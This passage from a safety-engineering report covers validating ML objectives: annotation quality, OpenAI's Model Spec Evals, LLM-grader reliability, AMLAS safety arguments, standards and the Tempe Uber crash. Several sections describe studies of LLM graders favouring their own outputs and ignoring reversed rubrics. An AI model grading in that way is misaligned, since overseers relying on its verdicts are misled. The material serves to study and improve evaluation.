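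Several interviewees blamed the way companies organise the work. Teams define requirements ad hoc while they collect the data, and some annotators don't know why they are labelling certain objects. A supervisor may change a label because they interpret it differently, not because the annotator made a mistake. One quality expert described cutting manual checks from 10 to 5 per cent of the labels to save money. Another interviewee estimated that fixing the problems caused by such savings costs three times as much as labelling properly in the first place. These figures come from individual recollections, so they are only rough indications.

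An interviewee at another supplier could not trace which version of the annotations had caused which problem. If the instructions change halfway through a project and nobody records which images follow the new ones, the dataset mixes labels made for two different objectives. Numbering each version of the instructions and storing that number with each label lets the team tell them apart. The interviewees also recommend testing the instructions on a small batch first and asking a domain expert about unclear cases instead of guessing.

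Saeeda and colleagues compiled a catalogue of 18 types of annotation error from the interviews, and practitioners found it useful for tracing faults and reviewing suppliers. They removed any type that came up three times or fewer, which keeps the list short, but a team that uses it as a safety checklist should add back the rare errors that could kill someone.

The companies that buy and sell labels also have to agree on what counts as good enough. *Automotive Perception Software Development* (2023), an interview study, described the choice of annotation metrics as an unsolved problem between partners. If a contract specifies only a kappa, the two sides could still measure it on different images.

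### How OpenAI grades its models

For language models, an automated grader replaces stored labels. OpenAI's Model Spec Evals, described in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), are a well-documented example. They contain 596 short test conversations, or prompts, for 225 clauses of the Model Spec.

Each prompt has a rubric, a short note on what counts as compliance in that case. In one prompt, the developer has set up a "HaikuBot" that must answer every message with a single haiku, and a user asks for three. Under the rubric, only a single haiku complies.

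Researchers wrote the prompts and rubrics with help from models such as GPT-5, and at least one researcher checked each prompt. To validate the rubrics, they wrote hypothetical responses to each prompt, had people label them as compliant or not, and checked whether grading with the rubric gave the same verdicts. When it didn't, they looked for the error in the rubric, the grader's interpretation of it or the human label.

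To test a model, OpenAI gives the model's response, the conversation, the rubric and the Model Spec to a grader, GPT-5 Thinking. The grader scores the response from 1 to 7 and gives a reason. It does this five times, and the response counts as compliant if the median score is 6 or 7. Scores of 4, 6, 7, 5 and 6 would pass because their median is 6, although their average is only 5.6. According to the documentation for OpenAI's *Model Spec Evals*, the published results use 20 responses to each prompt, which makes nearly 60,000 gradings for each model.

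Taking the median of several scores removes most random errors. If the grader wrongly fails a good response one time in ten, the median of five independent scores fails it less than one time in 100. But if the grader misreads a clause and wrongly passes a bad response nine times in ten, the median passes it more than 99 times in 100.

OpenAI published these results in March 2026:

| Model | Compliant responses |
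|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

All of these models now have successors. The safety and alignment chapters of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) have no section on these evaluations. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (29 October 2026) reorganises the Model Spec around five values, adds some sections and retires others. The March scores therefore measure compliance with an older version, and the rubrics need checking against the new one before anyone reuses them.

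### What the scores can hide

GPT-5 Thinking is both the grader and the model with the highest score. It beat the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking by two percentage points, or about 12 of the 596 prompts. That gap is small enough to be due to the choice of prompts, or to GPT-5 Thinking grading its own responses too generously. OpenAI's code lets users substitute another grader, so anyone could regrade the responses and see whether the order changes. Changing the grader would not remove GPT-5's influence completely, because GPT-5 also helped to write the test.

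Each clause has fewer than three prompts on average. If a model breaks a clause in one out of ten kinds of situation, three randomly chosen prompts will miss the problem 73 per cent of the time. Sampling 20 responses to each prompt doesn't help, because they all come from the same situations. The prompts also cover simple, everyday requests and leave out users who try to trick the model.

The overall score weights every prompt equally, so a model that failed the six most dangerous prompts and passed all the others would score 99 per cent. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously and recommend comparing models section by section. A sample run in the documentation supports this advice: GPT-4o mini complied in 62 per cent of cases overall, but in 70 per cent in the section on style and 39 per cent in the section on doing its best work.

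Validating the rubrics is the best part of the design because it allows for the human labels being wrong too. But Guo and Wolfe don't report how often the verdicts differed or how many people labelled each response. Hypothetical responses may also be easier to grade than real ones if their writers made them clearly good or clearly bad.

A wrong verdict can easily be mistaken for a fault in the model. In its system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI reports a score of 0.868 for handling hateful content, lower than for two of the other three models in the table. OpenAI investigated the low score and traced it to requests to translate such content, which its policies allow. A verdict that is wrong in the model's favour raises the score, so it is much less likely to attract attention, and a team has to look for it deliberately.

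### Do graders favour their own family?

Some of the best evidence comes from tasks where a program can check the grader. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models grade one another's outputs against yes-or-no criteria, such as containing no commas or passing a particular software test. They measured how often each grader passed criteria that an output had failed. They divided the grader's error rate on its own outputs by its error rate on those of unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

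GPT-5's ratio on programming tasks was 20, but it still gave the right verdict 97 per cent of the time. The ratio of two error rates can be very large even when both are small. On simple instructions like the one about commas, its ratio was about 1.5, with a margin of error that included 1.

No such program exists for medical conversations, so Pombal and colleagues compared each grader with the majority verdict of five models from different families. After an adjustment for its general strictness, GPT-5 scored itself about four points out of 100 higher than the panel did. The Claude and Llama graders showed no self-preference on this test. A four-point bonus would more than explain GPT-5 Thinking's lead over GPT-5.4 Thinking on the Model Spec Evals, but not its 17-point lead over GPT-4o.

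Newer models favour their own answers too. For *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model wrote each one. All eight placed their own answers higher than the other seven did, by 1.22 places on average. The difference ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Models also favoured answers from their own family, but with only two models per family, the study can't separate this from a preference for their own answers.

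A grader's bias towards its own answers can also depend on whether it scores or ranks them. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other graders did on a five-point scale, yet ranked them above 94 per cent of its competitors' answers. A bias measured in rankings may therefore not appear in a test that uses scores, like OpenAI's.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, offer a more innocent explanation for graders' apparent preference for their own answers. A model that can't solve a problem may also be unable to recognise a good solution, and will then sometimes choose its own bad answer by chance. To test this, they replaced the grader's own inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model. In one test, a small Qwen model gave its own worse answers an average probability of 37.6 per cent of being the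 better one, and gave other models' worse answers only 4.9 percentage points less. Across their experiments, this uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6 per cent of the apparent self-preference.

Most of the models in that study are old, and the objection applies less to the other two studies. When programming tasks were grouped by difficulty, GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups, though it disappeared in the easiest. Ansari and colleagues compare different graders on the same answer, so the answer's quality does not affect the comparison. However, their doctors have not finished reviewing the answers, so a grader that disagrees with the other seven might still be right.

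Self-preference therefore seems real in some current models, but its size depends on the model, the task and the measure. It may have little to do with recognising the author, since showing the authors' names reduced it slightly in Ansari's study. A model may instead write and grade according to the same idea of a good answer. That is still a problem for validation, because such a grader can't reveal that the idea is wrong.

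In Pombal's study, panels of graders from several model families reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it. A panel can also agree unanimously on a wrong judgement, so *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, recommends checking model graders against people or the task itself.

A quicker check can show whether a grader responds to the rubric at all. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports an experiment that reversed the meaning of the rubrics for 1,000 medical conversations and changed nothing else. Every verdict should have flipped, but only 17 per cent did in the pairs with Gemma and 32 per cent in those with Llama. A small, old model wrote the reversed rubrics, so some may have been poor. A team can reverse 20 of its own rubrics by hand in an hour.

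### When people change their criteria while grading

Comparing a grader with human judges assumes that the judges know what they want. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine software practitioners set up automatic checks for a model that extracted names from tweets. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they worked out many of those criteria by grading, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift.

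Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two of them required the extracted names to be proper nouns. At first they rejected any output that contained another kind of word, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to accept those in which most of the words were proper nouns.

Another criterion banned hashtags. One participant didn't want the model to extract "Nike" from "#Nike" at all, while another wanted it to extract "Nike" without the symbol. Both received the same automatic check, which only looked for the symbol, so its results matched only the second participant's grades.

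One participant twice gave a bad grade only to be consistent with earlier grades. Grading this way would raise a kappa score but hide that the participant had changed their mind.

Later work suggests that much of the variation is noise. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), 63 researchers rated a research idea, then rated it again among new ones, typically about three weeks later. The reliability of the ratings was 0.59, where 1 would mean identical scores. The average rose by 0.44 points out of 10, which could be chance. An individual's rating had to change by about 4.4 points before the change clearly exceeded the noise. The team had also tuned a system to the first ratings, and its apparent improvement disappeared after they corrected for the change in the ratings of the repeated idea. Judging a research idea is harder than checking a reply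 against a rule, so graders applying safety rules are probably more consistent. Including 20 old cases in each new batch would test this with little extra work.

*Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) accepts that criteria emerge during grading. It describes Attune, a tool that derives scoring rules from examples instead of asking users to state them all beforehand. This approach is sensible for a new task but carries a risk in a safety system. If people relax a requirement from "all" to "most" because the model can't meet it, they have changed the objective to fit the component's limitations. A reviewer who has seen 50 late stops in braking tests may start to find them normal.

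A grader who finds a criterion wrong should propose a change and explain why, but finish the batch under the old wording. If the people responsible for the objective accept the change, the team regrades the earlier cases. A change is a correction if it was made because the original wording missed a danger, but if it was made because too many outputs failed, it needs the same safety justification as any other relaxed requirement.

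### Sorting the disagreements

To check labels or a grader, a team draws a sample of outputs and has at least two people label them separately, without seeing the grader's verdicts. The team then compares all the verdicts and finds the cause of each disagreement, much as OpenAI does for its rubrics.

In an invented example, a rule requires any reply about a child's medicine to tell the parent to check the dose with a doctor or pharmacist. To keep the arithmetic short, the table compares one person's judgements with the grader's on 200 replies.

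| | Grader: compliant | Grader: violation |
|---|---|---|
| Person: compliant | 150 | 12 |
| Person: violation | 18 | 20 |

The grader finds 84 per cent of the replies compliant and the person 81 per cent. These totals are close because the errors in each direction partly cancel out, so a team that looked only at the totals would miss the errors. The two agree on 85 per cent of the replies, and chance agreement is 0.81 × 0.84 + 0.19 × 0.16 = 0.71, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) = 0.48. Most importantly, the grader passes 18 of the 38 replies that the person considers violations.

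A third colleague now reads the 30 disputed replies, without knowing which verdict came from the grader.

| Fault | Cases | Example | What the team does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 13 | The reply tells the parent to check the packet, and the text supports either verdict | Rewrites the rule and relabels every reply it affects |
| Grader | 10 | The reply suggests a pharmacist, but for a different medicine, and the grader passes it | Changes the grader's instructions or the grader |
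| Label | 7 | The person missed the advice in the last sentence | Corrects the label and looks for the same slip elsewhere |

Without the sorting, the team might have spent a week tuning the grader to match all 30 labels, which would have trained it to copy seven mistakes and one person's own interpretation of the rule.

Correcting the seven labels raises agreement from 170 to 177 replies, although the grader has not improved. The team has examined only disagreements, so its corrections can hardly lower agreement. The team should therefore also read perhaps 40 of the 170 replies on which the person and the grader agreed.

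No single kappa threshold suits every purpose, partly because kappa depends on the mix of cases. Suppose the same grader, with the same error rates, checks ordinary traffic in which 2 per cent of replies break the rule. Agreement with the person rises to 92 per cent, but kappa falls to 0.18. For a safety rule, it is better to set a limit on the share of violations that the grader passes. With only 38 violations in the sample, the true share could be from about 32 to 63 per cent, so the team needs to find more violations before it can rely on the figure.

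After the revisions, the team repeats the comparison on new replies, because it fitted the rule and the grader to the old ones. It should also record what the criteria mean and how it validated them. *LLJ Cards* (2026) provides questions for this record. If the grader model, the rule or the kind of request changes, the team has to repeat the comparison.

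## Presenting the evidence to an assessor and reopening the objective

An independent assessor judges whether the evidence for a component is good enough for it to enter service. Most teams will bring test results, which show whether the component meets its objective. The assessor also needs evidence that the objective was the right one. That evidence is easier to lose, because much of it is interpretations of the objective that the team rejected and objections it overruled.

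The assessor can begin by picking three or four objectives and writing down what each seems to require before opening the team's file. If the assessor's reading isn't in the file, the review probably missed it. The assessor can then trace each objective to its hazard and its tests, using original material where possible, including the reviewers' private lists as well as the minutes, both failed and passed tests, and the dated history of the wording.

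### The AMLAS argument for requirements

AMLAS includes a standard argument for this part of the safety case. Engineers draw it in Goal Structuring Notation, a kind of diagram in which each claim sits above whatever supports it and every box has a code. Filled in for the stop-sign detector, it looks like this. (SR1 to SR3 limit missed, false and misplaced signs. MLR1 requires an average precision of at least 0.90, and MLR2 extends it to bad weather, poor light and damaged signs.)

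| Code | Role in the argument | Entry for the stop-sign detector |
|---|---|---|
| G2.1 | Top claim | The trained detector satisfies SR1, SR2 and SR3 |
| J2.1 | Justification for the translation | How distances on the road became boxes in an image, and what MLR1 and MLR2 leave out |
| G2.2 | Claim that the model meets its requirements | The detector meets MLR1 and MLR2 on the verification data |
| G2.3 | Claim that those requirements are valid | Any detector that meets MLR1 and MLR2 also satisfies SR1, SR2 and SR3 |
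| J2.2 | Rationale for the validation approach | Why expert review and simulation would expose a detector that meets MLR1 but is unsafe |
| Sn2.1 | Validation results | The reviewers' findings, and simulated drives with detectors that only just meet MLR1 |

In the original pattern, G2.3 is the claim that the model's requirements are "a valid development" of the system's. The entry in the table is stricter, because a single counterexample can disprove it.

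Hawkins and colleagues want J2.1 to list anything the model's requirements don't cover, such as time limits that depend on the hardware. MLR1 has no time limit, so a detector could meet it and still take two seconds to process each image, during which the car would travel 32 metres at 16 metres per second. J2.1 should therefore name the document that limits the processing time.

A weak case is probably easiest to spot in J2.2. A rationale has to explain why the review could have found a serious fault, for example because one reader calculated how far a sign could be from its reported position and still count as correct. A statement such as "Domain experts reviewed the requirements" is not enough, because it only describes what happened.

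### A challenge that breaks the argument

In safety engineering, a defeater is a reason to doubt an argument. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for safety arguments at the consultancy Adelard, distinguish two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that a claim is false, while an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for it. If MLR1's only reviewers were the people who wrote it, that would undercut the support for G2.3 without showing that G2.3 was false.

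The difference between box overlap and distance rebuts G2.3. A detector can meet MLR1 with boxes that place a distant sign more than 30 metres from its true position, but SR3 allows an error of only 1.2 metres.

More tests of average precision can't answer this challenge, because the detector in the example would pass them. The team has to change the requirements, for instance by adding an MLR3 that limits the position error in metres for every sign the detector reports at the car's confidence threshold. The team can then test this requirement by driving past signs whose positions surveyors have measured. If the survey is accurate to 10 centimetres and the car's estimate of its own position is accurate to 30 centimetres, the team should accept a measured error of at most 80 centimetres, so that the true error can't exceed 1.2 metres.

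An error of 80 centimetres at 80 metres is 1 per cent, which is hard for one camera to achieve. The team may find that it needs a map or a second sensor, or that the car needs such accuracy only at shorter range. The team can check the 1.2-metre figure by simulating a detector that misplaces every sign by that distance towards the neighbouring road, and seeing whether the car obeys signs meant for other drivers. The assessor should see the original challenge, the new requirement and both sets of results. If the file contains only the new requirement, a later team will not know why it is there and may delete it to save money.

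### Judging the list of challenges

Bloomfield and colleagues collected challenges to requirements at two workshops and suggested answers to each. For four of the 18 challenges, they recommend an agile development process in which the team keeps revising the requirements. Such a process may be good practice, but it isn't evidence, and an assessor should ask which requirements the team revised and why. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that an answer may only reduce a doubt or force the team to claim less.

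Some challenges are too vague to be useful. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) uses 171 challenges that an AI system generated for two safety cases, one for adaptive cruise control and one for the machine protection system of CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Reviewers scored each component of a challenge 0 if it was absent or did not comply, 1 if it was generic, and 2 if it was specific and reasonable. One of the challenges is that nobody has analysed the inner workings of the radar and learning system, so its failures may be unpredictable. This objection applies to almost any neural network and gives the team nothing specific to test.

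*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) draws on 46 papers to propose a form for recording a challenge. The form has fields for the rationale, the reviewers' expertise, their disagreements, the remedy and the remaining risk. In one example, a drone's sensors disagree when an obstacle is partly hidden or the radar picture is cluttered, and the drone reacts late. The remedy on the card is to stop the camera from pointing too close to the sun, which helps with glare but not with radar clutter. The card also presents delays of more than 1.5 seconds as a breach of a two-second limit, although a delay of 1.6 seconds would be within it. An assessor can find both problems in a few minutes because the card puts the challenge next to the answer.

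Gohar and colleagues warn that a form doesn't prevent "defeater hacking", in which a team fills its case with minor challenges and leaves out the serious ones. If a team has closed 40 challenges without changing a requirement, the assessor should ask someone outside the project to propose a few more.

### What standards and law require

For cars, the main standard on intended behaviour is ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). It covers hazards that arise from "insufficiencies of specification" as well as from poor performance, so a carmaker must also check whether the specified behaviour is itself dangerous. A second edition was still a working draft in July 2026. ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles, adds how to derive safety requirements for an AI system and its data, and how to argue that the system meets them. Neither document sets its own scale for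 how independent reviewers must be. Carmakers usually take that scale from ISO 26262, the standard on equipment faults, which requires more independence as the risk rises.

UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, requires an independent assessment, though the assessor may work for the company that makes the product. The National Academies cite the standard as a good example of the safety-case approach.

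In its guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects applicants to describe how people will use the system, define its operating domain, and capture and validate its requirements. It also expects independent checks on the development process. The guidance covers systems that assist people or work with them, but not more autonomous ones.

ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024), written for European space projects, does not cover the most critical software. It defines validation as confirming that the data and the model fully implement the baseline requirements, which is closer to what this report calls verification. A team could therefore validate a stop-sign detector against MLR1 without asking whether MLR1 was right. As a rule of thumb, the handbook suggests a score above 0.9 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, and advises discarding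 models below 0.8. It adds that the acceptable level depends heavily on the application, but a hurried team could easily copy the numbers without that caveat. The handbook considers it desirable that an independent examination be possible, but does not require one.

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the intended purpose, the main design choices and "what the system is designed to optimise for". Providers must also test the system against metrics and thresholds they set beforehand. These duties don't apply directly to cars and aircraft, whose own approval laws are meant to take them into account. An infusion pump that adjusts a patient's treatment would normally need an outside body's assessment under medical-device law, but for most other high-risk uses the provider checks its own compliance. The Act originally set August 2026 and August 2027 as the starting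 dates for most high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving them to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, so a team should check the current text for its date.

| Document | Edition or date | Status | Independent review |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | First edition, June 2022 | Voluntary standard | Level left to the wider safety process |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | First edition, December 2024 | Voluntary specification | Level left to the wider safety process |
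| UL 4600 | Third edition, March 2023 | Voluntary standard | Required, but may be in-house |
| EASA guidance | Second issue, March 2024 | Guidance; EASA proposed formal specifications in November 2025 | Expected for the development process |
| ECSS handbook | First issue, November 2024 | Guidance | Left open |
| EU AI Act | In force since August 2024, with duties phased in | Law | Required for some products only |

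Where these documents call for independence, it applies to the product, the process or the safety case as a whole. None appears to require reviewers to write down their own reading of an objective before comparing it with anyone else's, so a team can comply with all six and still fail to notice that an objective can be read in more than one way.

The standards need interpreting too. The Safety Critical Systems Club (2020), a professional network, uses words like "appropriate" and "suitable" in its objectives for autonomous systems, and expects users to describe and justify how they interpret these words. A team could do the same for any standard it follows.

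### A record for each objective

A page or two per objective is enough. The examples below are for the rewritten SR1, which requires at least 12 detections of a sign between 80 and 50 metres in 99.9 per cent of approaches.

| Entry | Example | How an omission shows |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | The full text, with a version number and date | The requirement and the test report use different limits, as SMIRK's did |
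| Intent | The car stops at every stop sign that applies to it | Nobody can decide a new case, such as a stop sign held by a road worker |
| Readings considered and rejected | "95 per cent of all frames together", rejected because the detector could miss one sign in 20 | A new supplier tests against the rejected reading |
| Reviewers | Their expertise, their stake in the project and the documents they saw | All the findings are of one kind, such as faults in the metric |
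| Dissent | One reviewer wanted to include signs that are more than half hidden; the safety manager refused and gave a reason | A difficult objective has a unanimous review, or an old objection resurfaces after an accident |
| Human criterion and its source | How often a careful driver misses a stop sign, with the study and its date | The limit is a round number that nobody can explain |
| Tests | Simulated drives with a detector that only just passes, then road tests of the real one | Every test is of the trained model and none is of the objective |

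If a team records dissent and its answer to it, the assessor can see that the team considered the objection, which the assessor might well have raised anyway. Dissent is also the entry a team will be most tempted to leave out, because it gives the assessor an objection to use. Gohar and colleagues point out that an auditor can learn as much from a rejected argument as from an accepted one.

### The Tempe crash

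On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian, because its design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it repeatedly failed to predict that she would walk into the car's lane.

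The software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before the collision. Uber had programmed the car to wait one second before braking hard, so that it would not do so for false alarms, and relied on the human operator to act in the meantime. The car travelled nearly 20 metres in that second. Even after the delay, it would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it would warn the operator and slow down gradually. The car hit Herzberg at about 63 km/h.

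The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator looking at a phone instead of the road, and it listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors. The one-second delay worked as Uber had designed it. It served the same purpose as SR2 and SMIRK's limit on ghost braking, but it also delayed braking for people who were really there.

An AMLAS argument about the detector alone might not have revealed this. The pattern's first stage explicitly assumes, in A1.1, that the system's safety process has identified the right requirements for the component. If that process considers only pedestrians at crosswalks, the car can still be dangerous even when every claim below A1.1 is sound. Hawkins and colleagues say that the safety case for the whole system has to support this assumption, so the assessor should ask to see that support too. Bloomfield and colleagues'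 templates cover the system's own requirements, and they give the belief that pedestrians always keep to crossings as an example of an assumption that could invalidate those requirements.

After the crash, Uber removed the delay, kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In Uber's simulation of the same event, the revised software recognised Herzberg at about 88 metres and began to brake more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. The result is encouraging, but the engineers already knew what the car would meet. A stronger test would have used cases they hadn't seen, such as someone pushing a wheelchair or picking up dropped shopping in the road.

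### What should reopen the objective

After an incident, the team should first check whether the component violated the wording of its objective. If it did, the component needs fixing. If it complied and someone was still hurt or nearly hurt, the objective is at fault, and retraining the model to the same objective may reproduce the problem. In that case, the team should restrict the system's use until they have revised the wording, and check whether any of the readings they rejected or objections they overruled would have prevented the harm.

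A system's operating domain can change even when the system stays where it is, and this is harder to recognise than a carmaker's entry into another country. Hawkins and colleagues mention models that predict which COVID-19 patients in intensive care will die. The predictions are highly sensitive to the criteria for admission, which depend on demand and capacity. If a hospital fills up over a weekend, its model may therefore be used on a different kind of patient by Monday. Similarly, if pedestrians learn that automated cars always stop, they may step out with less warning, and a braking distance that was once short enough may become too long.

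Developers should at least repeat the tests after retraining a model or compressing it to run on smaller hardware, as ECSS advises for compressed models. They should also review the objective, because the new model may exploit a loophole that the old one never reached. ECSS describes two cautious ways to introduce an update. In a shadow deployment, the new model runs alongside the old one but controls nothing, while in a canary deployment it handles a small share of real cases. For a car's brakes, the shadow deployment should come first, because any real case could involve a pedestrian. It also gives reviewers disagreements between the two models to examine. If the models disagree on one frame in 1,000, a camera taking ten frames a second will produce 36 disagreements an hour, and some of them may be cases that the objective's wording doesn't settle.

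The human standard can also change while the model and the requirement's wording stay the same. In a study of retinal images cited by Hawkins and colleagues, a model's errors fell by 30 per cent when three specialists settled each label by discussion instead of by majority vote. A requirement to match the specialists 95 per cent of the time would have meant something different after the switch. A new legal definition of careful driving would similarly change the meaning of a braking system's requirements.

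Each trigger in the record needs a measurable limit, a named person and an interim measure. For SR2, the record might specify that if the fleet brakes for non-existent stop signs more than twice in 1,000 miles in any month, the safety engineer reopens the requirement within five days, and the cars avoid the affected roads until the review is finished. These numbers are invented. A team should choose its own before the cars go into service, because afterwards people may have a reason to explain false stops away.
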